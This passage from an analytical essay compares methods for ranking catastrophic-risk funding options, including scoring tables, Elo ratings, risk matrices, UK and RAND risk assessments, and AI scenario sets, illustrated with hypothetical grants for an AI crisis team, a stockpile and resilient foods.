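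Zero usually stands for the worst level under consideration, so even with careful totals we can compare the gaps between them but not their ratios. A funder who wants to divide benefits by costs and buy the best set of options needs a scale on which zero means "not worth any money". For public spending, British policy allows multi-criteria analysis only for assessing a long list, and officials must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. The Treasury's manual rejects "simple scoring and weighting" altogether, and our table probably falls into that category because the panel never defined what a 4 for tractability means.

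### Counting the same fact twice

R may lead because the panel counted one advantage twice. Effective Altruism Concepts cites Robert Wiblin's argument that the boundaries between the three criteria are vague enough to cause double counting. If few people work on resilient foods, the cheapest and most promising experiments have not been done, so the problem looks tractable as well as neglected. If the panel had counted that advantage once and given R only 3 for tractability, R's total would fall to 11, level with P and Q.

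Raters can also inflate a result by defining the problem more broadly. Lizka imagines a project to vaccinate 100 people. Its advocate redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people whom nobody can reach because they live in a war zone. Importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. By a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100, so the advocate lowers it by at most that much. The project now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

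Something similar could have happened with P. A rater might give it 5 for importance by considering AI catastrophes of every kind, then 4 for neglectedness by counting only the money spent on response teams. The neglectedness score would be lower if the rater counted all the work that reduces the same risk. Lizka recommends using the same boundaries throughout, and trusts these calculations mainly for narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes. The problems that P, Q and R address are broad and differ from one another.

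*Against neglectedness* objects to using neglectedness as a criterion. Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish as spending grows, but the criterion ignores how steeply they diminish. It also fails for projects that achieve little until all their parts are in place. A half-complete AI response team might have no authority to act, so the first dollar spent on it could achieve less than the last. The essay argues that even a shallow investigation of a problem provides much better evidence than its neglectedness does, which seems right when a funder is comparing four specific options.

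### How a poor option can change the winner

In one common form of scoring, the worst option on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100. The guide calls this a local scale, because its limits depend on the options being compared. It can lead to rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others.

Suppose the panel converts its scores to local scales and weights importance at one half and the other criteria at a quarter each. P has the highest total, 62.5. Someone then proposes T, which scores 1, 3 and 3. T is dominated by S, and nobody wants to fund it.

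| Option | Total before T | Total after T |
|---|---|---|
| P | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Q | 50 | 62.5 |
| R | 50 | 75 |
| S | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| T | – | 12.5 |

R now ranks above P, though nobody has learned anything new about either. T's very low importance extended the scale downward, so R's importance score rose from 0 to 50 while P's stayed at 100.

The panel should have changed its weights when the swing in importance grew from two points to four. Importance should now have four times the weight of each other criterion instead of twice, which gives P 75 and Q and R 67 each. Scales with fixed limits, set before anyone knows the options, also avoid the problem. A panel that neither adjusts its weights nor fixes its scales can be manipulated, because anyone who prefers R can help it by nominating a hopeless rival.

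### What visible weights are worth

Defenders of scoring often accept that weights are subjective and, like advocates of explicit models, argue that this is a reason to publish the weights. Outsiders can see from the panel's table that P wins only when importance gets extra weight, and can argue about whether it should get that weight.

This would help with the panel at the end of the previous section, where AI specialists preferred P and pandemic specialists preferred Q. If the two groups give similar scores but different weights, they disagree about values, and the funder has to decide whose values to follow. If their scores differ, they disagree about facts, and more evidence or discussion might help. Asking experts for scores and decision-makers for weights makes the two kinds of disagreement easier to separate.

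But the choice of criteria needs as much scrutiny as the weights, because overlapping criteria can give one consideration extra weight that the published weights don't show. If the panel replaced importance with two criteria, "deaths" and "damage to civilization", and gave each option its old importance score on both, importance would count twice. P would win with 16 even though every criterion had an equal weight.

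### The record in health emergencies

Public-health agencies have used multi-criteria scoring more than funders of work on global catastrophes have. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* (Gaievskyi, Delfrate and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 applications, nearly all to infectious diseases, and found no standard method. The number of criteria ranged from 3 to 98, and 14 studies didn't explain where their criteria came from. The most common way of setting weights, used in 27 studies, was the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives them from pairwise comparisons. The Government Analysis Function cautions that this process allows inconsistent preferences, with unpredictable consequences, and doesn't support swing weighting unless analysts modify it.

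About two-thirds of the studies dealt with uncertainty, most often by changing the weights to see whether the results held. Only five validated their results against objective data.

*A Rapid Literature Review of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Methods* (Zhao, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examined 54 studies of health threats and interventions. Many found their rankings robust when analysts varied the inputs, but varying the weights can't reveal an error in the scores. Seventeen studies acknowledged that subjectivity remained in the choice of criteria, the weights or the scores, and some mentioned the influence of recent events, such as a pandemic leading raters to score avian flu highly.

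Nearly half the studies said that the method had helped the decision process, mainly by giving people from different fields a structure for working together. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that they chose better interventions. There is also little evidence for comparisons like the one between P and Q. Only one of the 54 studies ranked different kinds of threat, and it compared infectious with non-infectious diseases, which have far more in common than pandemics and AI.

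### Impact multipliers

Founders Pledge uses more specific criteria, which it calls impact multipliers. These are features that make some funding opportunities in a field much more effective than others. In biosecurity, they include a focus on extreme threats, methods that work against any pathogen, and advocacy to redirect other people's resources. Q has the first two features but not the third, because money spent on a stockpile only buys equipment.

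*How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (2023), by Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, uses a model to compare two fictional organizations. A promotes carbon removal in Europe, and B promotes advanced geothermal energy in the United States. The model covers seven features, including the technology, the region, the strength of the organization and the chance that someone else would have paid anyway. Each simulation draws a value for each feature, to reflect uncertainty, and multiplies the values together. B's expected impact averages 123 and A's 3.7, a ratio of 33 (the brief gives it as about 40), and B has the higher impact in 91% of the simulations.

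Ackva and colleagues want to show that a funder can compare two options fairly confidently without knowing the absolute effect of either. For instance, advocacy might multiply impact by anything from 5 to 20, but both organizations being compared use it, so that uncertainty cancels. They overstate the uncertainty about absolute effects, however, by multiplying four ranges (3, 10, 10 and 10) to get 3,000 times. If the factors are independent and lognormal, the combined range is only about 63 times.

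The 91% depends on inputs that include rough judgements, such as how well each technology would hedge against bad climate futures. Founders Pledge also identifies its multipliers separately for each field, so it has no common list for comparing P with Q.

### From Petrov points to Elo ratings

Founders Pledge used to estimate absolute effects in Petrov points, named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer widely credited with preventing a nuclear war in 1983. One point meant improving the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a percent per million dollars spent. A $100 million project that raised the value of the future by 0.001% would have scored 1,000 points.

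Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* explains why the organization gave up its earlier estimates. Staff had to hold long group discussions to produce each estimate and meet again to update it. The estimates were still subjective, and outsiders found their unit hard to understand. In 2023 a researcher, Tom Barnes, suggested borrowing the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players.

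Researchers now compare two funding opportunities at a time, decide which is better, and defend the verdict by pointing to impact multipliers. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if its victory was unexpected. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A wins, its rating rises by k × (1 − E_A), where k is the largest possible change, which Founders Pledge sets at 32. It then converts the ratings to a scale that makes large differences easier to see:

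transformed rating = 100 × 10^((R − 1000)/200)

Founders Pledge illustrates this with two fictional organizations. BioPSA, which briefs the American government on biological risks, is new and starts with a rating of 1000, or 100 on the transformed scale. VaccDev, which works on vaccines, is rated about 1156, or 603 transformed. The researchers prefer BioPSA because it covers all biological threats and influences government spending. Based on the ratings, BioPSA had a 29% chance of winning, so it gains 32 × 0.71, or about 23 points. Its transformed rating rises to 130, and VaccDev's falls to 462.

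BioPSA then wins two of three comparisons with other organizations and finishes with a rating of 160. VaccDev's rating is still nearly three times as high, even though BioPSA won the only direct comparison between them. BioPSA would have needed four straight wins over VaccDev to overtake it. However good a new option is, its rating can't exceed 145 after one comparison, and it needs at least 13 comparisons to reach 10,000. Founders Pledge says that ratings need multiple comparisons to approach an option's true value, but it also lists the ability to produce a rating from a single comparison as an advantage.

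### What an Elo-style rating measures

In chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 76% chance of winning. Founders Pledge also stipulates that this gap represents a tenfold difference in impact, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it. Together, these two rules make the estimated impact ratio between two options equal to the square of the odds of winning. A 90% chance of winning, or odds of nine to one, therefore becomes an 81-fold difference in impact.

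This system treats certainty that one option is better as a measure of how much better it is. P+, the improved response team from the earlier example, removes 10% more of the AI risk than P for the same cost, so any competent panel would prefer it every time. If the two start with equal ratings and P+ keeps winning, the system rates it more than ten times as good as P after nine comparisons and a hundred times as good after thirty. Each further win widens the gap, although P+ remains only 10% better.

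The tenfold rule would be correct if raters perceived the base-10 logarithm of each option's benefit with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 (a factor of ten). An option ten times as good as another would then win about 76% of the time, as the rule requires. If the standard deviation is 0.3 (a factor of two), the same option wins 99% of the time, and one that wins 76% of the time is only twice as good. So a funder would have to measure its raters' errors before turning win rates into ratios of impact.

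The raters' errors would also have to be independent from one comparison to the next. If the same researchers apply the same multipliers ten times, the tenth verdict adds almost nothing to the first, but the ratings are calculated as if it were new evidence.

Founders Pledge claims only that untransformed ratings accurately represent relative value "under certain assumptions". It is considering recording probabilities instead of wins and losses. Recording a 90% chance that A is better would stop the gap from growing forever, but the gap would settle at the same 81-fold difference. The ratings are easier to defend as a quick way to rank similar options and to make researchers explain their verdicts.

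It isn't clear how much Founders Pledge relies on pairwise comparisons now, because its internal ratings are confidential. Its *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026), which introduces a talk on its climate work, traces its framework to 2021 and offers to share the tool with organizations in other fields. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) justifies five grants, worth over $1 million in total, by the gaps they would fill, such as regulators' limited capacity to test AI models. It reports no ratings or scores, so outsiders can't tell whether pairwise comparisons influenced the choice.

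### Asking how many times better

Asking people to estimate relative impact is a more direct way to learn about it. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, they said how many times as valuable one was as the other.

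The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much they differed in value. One researcher's values spanned about five powers of ten and another's nearly thirteen. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but in a direct comparison Yagudin put the figure at 33. Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as close to the truth, but became more sceptical after seeing the results.

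The researchers spent only an hour or two each, and more time would probably have made them more consistent. But they were judging finished work, which should be easier than judging what P might achieve. Their rankings may also have been similar partly because some of the works were easy to compare, such as Shannon's work and a forum comment, whereas a shortlist of good grants would be harder to rank.

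The pattern fits the view of the Government Analysis Function, which says that people give repeatable answers about which option they prefer, but much less repeatable answers about how strongly they prefer it. It recommends asking people to rank the options first, then asking how strongly they prefer one to another.

Analysts can also use the contradictions. Suppose a rater says that Q is four times as good as P, that R is three times as good as Q, and that R is six times as good as P. The first two answers imply that R is 12 times as good as P, twice the direct answer. A commenter suggested to Sempere that the options be placed on a logarithmic scale at the positions that minimize the squared errors. This spreads the discrepancy evenly across the three answers, making Q about 3.2 times and R about 7.6 times as good as P. The size of the adjustment shows how far to trust the rater. Jonas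 Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* develops statistical methods for estimating values and measuring consistency in this kind of data.

These checks need more comparisons than a bare ranking does. Comparing every pair among 20 options takes 190 judgements, and eight of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed already described multi-criteria scoring as demanding and time-consuming. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025) describes a method that reduces the number of values in the model from 190 to 20 and makes the answers consistent by design. This is much easier for the raters, but a funder who wants to know how reliable the raters are should still ask some redundant questions. Yagudin's contradiction was found only because the exercise included a direct comparison as well as the chain.

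## Government risk registers and hazard-by-hazard assessments

The British and American governments have both made official comparisons of catastrophes. Both governments began with lists of threats rather than possible grants, so officials then had to work out what the comparisons implied for spending.

### The likelihood-impact grid

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot it on a grid. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven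 dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and international order.

This is multi-criteria scoring with only two criteria, and it is popular for similar reasons. A grid keeps a workshop focused, and anyone can read the result. But it discards a lot of information, especially at the top of the impact scale, where "catastrophic" has no upper limit. The 2026 grid puts a pandemic that could make half the population ill in the same cell as a loss of drinking water, and a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies in the same cell as heatwaves and floods. The second pairing reflects the register's focus on harm to the UK and its interests, which also means that a funder concerned with the whole world can't adopt the ratings.

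### How a grid can rank a smaller risk higher

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. He defined a risk's size as its likelihood times its severity. The example below uses the British likelihood bands and invented impact bands, in which level 4 means 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and level 5 means more than 10,000. Like many organizations, the table ranks risks by multiplying their likelihood and impact scores.

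| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 6% | 1,500 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 90 |
| Engineered pandemic | 4% | 90 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3.6 million |
| Dam failure | 4% | 9,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 360 |

The leak ranks first although it has the fewest expected deaths. It outranks the dam failure because their likelihoods, 6% and 4%, fall in different bands, while their death tolls, 1,500 and 9,000, fall in the same one. Narrower bands would reduce this error, but they would do little to correct the pandemic's rank unless the scale also had more levels at the top.

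Grids do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, and Cox found that they can then be less accurate than choosing at random. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two values for every risk add up to 0.75. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is rated low on both, and its likelihood multiplied by its severity is 0.14. A risk at 0.6 and 0.15 gets a higher rating because it is high on one scale, but its product is only 0.09. Whenever the grid rates one of these risks above another, it ranks them in the wrong order, so choosing at random would be more accurate. The worst catastrophes also tend to be rare, though real risks don't follow such an exact pattern.

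Cox also worked out which grids avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for a general audience. If every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one, no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red. That band includes risks with almost no chance of happening, whose expected harm is close to zero. So on a grid with an upper limit on severity, the designer cannot both meet this condition and mark very unlikely catastrophes in red.

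Because of these faults, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing grids altogether with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That is good advice for floods, but for an AI catastrophe, officials would first need probabilities they could defend. Even a correct ranking of risks would leave out what each intervention costs and how much risk it removes.

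### Planning for influenza

Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and it was equally prominent in the public register, which began in 2008. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official COVID-19 inquiry, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The assessments contained only two worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease. These were the deaths that officials assumed in each:

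| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the second scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. They had no scenario for a new virus that was not influenza but could spread as widely.

The two columns also rest on different assumptions about the response. For influenza, officials left out any countermeasures because they considered the effect hard to predict. For the 2019 figure for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Some of the 4,000-fold gap between the scenarios therefore came from these assumptions, which a reader couldn't have known from the grid.

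A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary combined figures in another questionable way. It put a 3% annual chance of a pandemic, based on the three that occurred in the twentieth century, beside a worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths. The 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, including a mild one. Baum found the same mismatch between probability and severity in most estimates for nuclear war.

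Hallett identified five flaws in the government's approach to risk. The government relied too heavily on one scenario, and it planned to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it. It neglected knock-on effects, including those of its own response. For example, nobody had fully assessed the risks of a lockdown, and lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. The government also paid too little attention to people who were already vulnerable, and it didn't connect its risk assessment to practical capabilities such as testing and tracing.

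The ranking may have been right, since Hallett accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to assume that the top scenario represented all the others, so a more accurate ranking would not have fixed the problem. A government choosing between influenza drugs and a broader measure, such as protective equipment that works against any pathogen, would have done better to ask which would still help if the next virus was not influenza.

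Several warnings came before the coronavirus pandemic, although it looks more foreseeable to an inquiry with hindsight than it did in 2019. One concern in a 2010 review of the response to swine flu was that people would mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. In 2013 the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that officials used the assessment only "variably" for decisions about prevention. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, defended the use of few scenarios and told the inquiry that her team lacked the capacity for more. Limited resources were part of the obstacle, as they were for the better methods that Beard and colleagues reviewed.

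Hallett also wants officials to give likelihood less weight, because it is hard to estimate and unlikely events still need plans. This is sensible for a government deciding which emergencies to consider, but less helpful for dividing a budget, since almost any imaginable disaster has a large impact. Ignoring likelihood altogether would mean treating a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-ten event as equally urgent.

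### Time limits, likelihood limits and AI

Before the pandemic, officials dropped risks that fell below a minimum likelihood. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. The 2019 assessment set the limit at 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. These rules kept the lists manageable, much like the plausibility threshold that Cremer and Kemp suggested, but they ignored severity. The 2019 limit would have excluded an event with a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 40,000 expected deaths.

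The current register looks two years ahead for malicious threats, which can change quickly, and five years ahead for everything else. These periods suit emergency planners but are less suitable for judging an intervention like R (the resilient-food pilot), which might take most of five years to produce anything and then be useful for decades.

AI has no position of its own on the grid because the grid covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or ways of life, and includes it among the 26 risks in its *Chronic risks analysis*. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios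 in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register covers these scenarios.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement because a separate entry for AI-enabled attacks, for example, could double-count the danger of cyberattacks, which AI makes faster and easier. But a loss-of-control incident that unfolded over a few days would fit the government's own definition of an acute risk. While such an incident is missing from the risk grid, officials who want to fund P (the AI crisis-response team) can't cite a rating for the emergency it would handle or compare that emergency with a pandemic.

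### Testing capabilities instead of ranking threats

The British government also runs an exercise that does not rank threats. In its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials examined whether each of 23 response capabilities could cope with the reasonable worst-case scenarios. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says that a dedicated team red-teamed the assessment for the first time, deliberately looking for its weaknesses.

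This addresses Hallett's complaint that nobody had connected risks to capabilities. It also brings officials closer to choosing between interventions, because money might fill a capability gap. If the assessors found that hospitals would run out of masks in several scenarios, Q would become a candidate without any estimate of which scenario was most likely. They would still need to know what Q costs and how much harm the gap would cause before they could rank Q against S (the warning and coordination centre). The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't check its judgements.

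The test's results also depend on the scenarios. If the worst case for a new disease still assumed 200 deaths, a health service could pass the test and then be overwhelmed by a pandemic like COVID-19. The government has since widened its pandemic scenario to cover all five routes of transmission. It is also reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, but it won't apply the lessons until 2027.

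The choice of scenarios can shape a government's priorities. In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security drew up a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, pilots a similar method for AI crises.

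For example, suppose planners rank capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they help. A capability that helps only against terrorists can score up to 12, while one that helps only in the other emergencies can score at most 3. The first can look four times as valuable, though nobody has estimated that terrorism is four times as likely or as harmful. Weighting the scenarios by probability would correct this, but it would require the estimates that planners were trying to avoid.

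The imbalance may have done less damage than it appears, because a biological attack and a natural epidemic require many of the same medical supplies. Mengesha and colleagues also object to the age of the scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

In 2022 Congress required American homeland security officials to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The officials commissioned RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which a team led by Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan published in 2024. It takes six hazards in turn and reports how likely each is, how good the evidence is and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade:

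| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and global effects | Steady or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
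| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

RAND gives probabilities for eruptions and impacts, where there is a physical record, but doesn't base the whole assessment on probabilities. That would be difficult because the estimates in the table run from negligible to over 80%, and almost nobody defends the average. Nuclear risk can also change quickly because it depends on the decisions of a few leaders, and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends partly on safety choices that people have yet to make.

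The team could still say which way most of the risks were moving, because that takes less evidence than measuring their size. It attributed the changes to four factors: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and interactions between the hazards. AI, for instance, may increase the risks of nuclear war and pandemics. These findings can help a government decide what to monitor, but they can't be used to rank the hazards, because a rising risk could be one that goes from 0.01% to 0.02% or one that goes from 10% to 11%.

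RAND also lists ways to reduce each risk, but doesn't rank them or estimate their costs or effects. The list still shows why likelihood is a poor guide to spending. Over five years, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 3,000 and that of a globally devastating asteroid impact about 1 in 2 million, so a register following the UK's 2014 rule would have included the eruption and excluded the asteroid. But RAND knows of no credible way to prevent an eruption, while people might be able to deflect an asteroid if they detect it early enough.

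Some measures recur across hazards. RAND suggests food stockpiles for nuclear war, replacement resources for people affected by a supereruption, and a more resilient civilization in case of an asteroid impact. An intervention that could contribute to all three isn't necessarily better than one that addresses a single hazard, because helping a little in three disasters may be worth less than helping a lot in one.

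For AI, RAND lists several ways to prevent harm or limit it early, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to roll back a faulty system. It marks response and recovery, the category where P would belong, "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. RAND seems to dismiss this category too quickly. A team with broad powers could be worth having because nobody knows what form the emergency will take, and RAND itself recommends adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve. More broadly, it advises making detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and funding research where better evidence could reduce the uncertainty. This helps a government decide what kind of work to fund for each hazard, but not how to divide $100 million between P and Q.

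## Scenarios and simulation exercises

Like RAND, scenario planners are uncertain what form an AI emergency would take, but they respond differently, by describing several possible forms and working out what P, the response team, would achieve in each. Convergence Analysis recommends this approach for AI, where forecasts have a poor record, because a funder who prepares for several futures depends less on any one prediction.

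### From one parameter to a grid

Planners build scenarios from strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that determine which interventions would help. The economist Anton Korinek used only one, the time until AGI, to describe three futures: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five years.

The AI company Anthropic also judged its own plan by varying one parameter, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. The plan is to develop better safety techniques and better ways to measure how safe a system is. If safety is easy, the techniques help developers build beneficial systems and the measurements confirm that they are safe. If it is moderately hard, the techniques may be what prevents a catastrophe. If it is impossible, the techniques will fail, but the measurements could convince other people of the danger. Anthropic can therefore defend the plan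 without predicting how hard safety will be, although it hasn't shown that the plan is the best one available in any of the three cases.

Combining Korinek's three dates for AGI with Anthropic's three levels of AI safety difficulty gives a grid of nine scenarios. A grid can reveal effects that neither parameter shows alone. People who worry about AI might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but Convergence Analysis points out that they could prefer the earlier date if safety is easy.

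Interventions can depend on combinations in the same way. Suppose P's success depends on how fast an emergency unfolds and on whether P can legally shut down data centres. These are invented figures for the lives it would save in expectation:

| | Harm builds over weeks | Harm comes within hours |
|---|---|---|
| P can order a shutdown | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| P can only give advice | 3,000 | 0 |

An analyst who starts from the bottom right and changes one parameter at a time finds that a slower emergency saves 3,000 more lives and the legal power saves 2,000 more. Adding these gives 5,000 for both together, but the true figure is eight times as high. The grid also shows how to improve P. Nobody can choose the speed of the emergency, but a legislature can grant the legal power. A private funder can't, so a parameter that one actor can choose may be fixed for another.

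### Too many combinations to inspect

Each new parameter multiplies the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for direct reasoning at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit with five parameters when they studied whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Four of the parameters, such as the speed of AI development, had three values each, and the fifth had six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. They judged the law against each parameter separately, so they had only 18 values to consider. This is much less work, but it can miss interactions between parameters, like the one that makes P so much more useful in one cell of the grid.

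In general morphological analysis, analysts start with every combination of values, check each pair, and discard any scenario containing two values that can't occur together. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines future civilizations that astronomers could detect from a distance, rated each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only pairs rated 2 or 3. This left three viable combinations of economy, politics and society. An AI model supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the final decisions.

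Checking pairs is far easier than checking whole scenarios. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 parameters, ranging from the speed of AI progress to the strength of international governance. Four parameters have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs of values from different parameters. (The paper counts 47 values, but its own multiplication implies 46.)

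The researchers asked people with varying knowledge of AI risk to rate each value, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of values, and a clustering algorithm sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, from which they wrote four stories:

- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- In *Accelerating Change*, blocs of nations compete while technology outpaces institutions.
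- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general intelligence emerges from many AI systems communicating with one another.
- In *Emergence*, an arms race leads to a sudden leap in a non-Western country within 20 years.

The reduction from 15 million to four is less objective than it looks, because the algorithm produces as many groups as its user requests. Kilian and colleagues could have asked for two or ten. The 1,120 pairs also exceed the number of distinct pairs the values can form, so the consistency check seems to have removed very little.

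Averaging causes a bigger problem, because respondents rated each value on its own. A fast leap in capability had a likelihood score of 45, arrival in more than 40 years scored 43, and arrival within 20 years scored 42. A fast leap therefore averages 44 with the distant date and 43.5 with the near one. Yet the study found a strong negative correlation between the ratings for a fast leap and for the distant date. The averages omit this correlation, which a planner needs to decide whether two values belong in the same scenario.

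Convergence Analysis notes that the four stories can be only as accurate as the experts who supplied the ratings. Those experts thought arrival within 20 years was the least likely of three options, and the study rated *Emergence*, the only story with that timing, less likely than the others. AI progress since 2022 has made its timing look the most realistic of the four. Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to map plausible futures, not predict one, but a funder who prepared mainly for the higher-rated stories would have planned for too slow a change.

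Analysts can test how much a set of scenarios depends on the scores used to build it. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a panel of AI-simulated experts scored how strongly each development would influence the others. The researchers then added random errors to the scores and checked which scenarios remained consistent. Those that did don't depend on the exact scores. This check doesn't establish whether real experts would have given similar scores.

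### Four trajectories and the case for a halt

Many AI scenario sets use no algorithm. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and eventually do so. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies develop AI with little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

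Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory on four risks:

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Harmful lock-in" means the world gets stuck with bad conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher conclude that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk, and they want governments to start building the legal and technical capacity for one, including ways to monitor AI chips. They argue that this capacity would also help against terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control could still support building it.

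The two authors assigned the ratings themselves, and they start from the view that loss of control is the default outcome if companies soon build AI far beyond human ability. The ranking doesn't depend on that view. If we change every rating for loss of control to "low", Off Switch and Halt is still at least as good as each alternative on every other risk.

The result depends much more on the assumption that countries achieve the halt. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but their risk ratings apply to a world where the halt has already happened. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% after a successful halt, 40% under a national project, and 50% under Light-Touch, which is where a failed attempt at a halt leads. Attempting a halt is then safer than the national project only if the attempt has more than a 22% chance of success. The table also omits the harm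 from delaying AI's benefits, which Barnett and Scher acknowledge separately.

The agenda is less informative about individual grants. One of its roughly 400 research questions is how governments and AI projects should respond to an emergency, which is P's job. A response team could be useful under Light-Touch as well as before a halt, so a funder could support P without deciding which trajectory is best. The funder would still have to compare P with other uses of its money.

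### What a think tank left out

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five AI scenarios with two endings each. Its staff started with 25 parameters and chose nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Each parameter could be yes or no, which gave 512 combinations. The staff used their own judgement to discard combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, reviewed the drafts.

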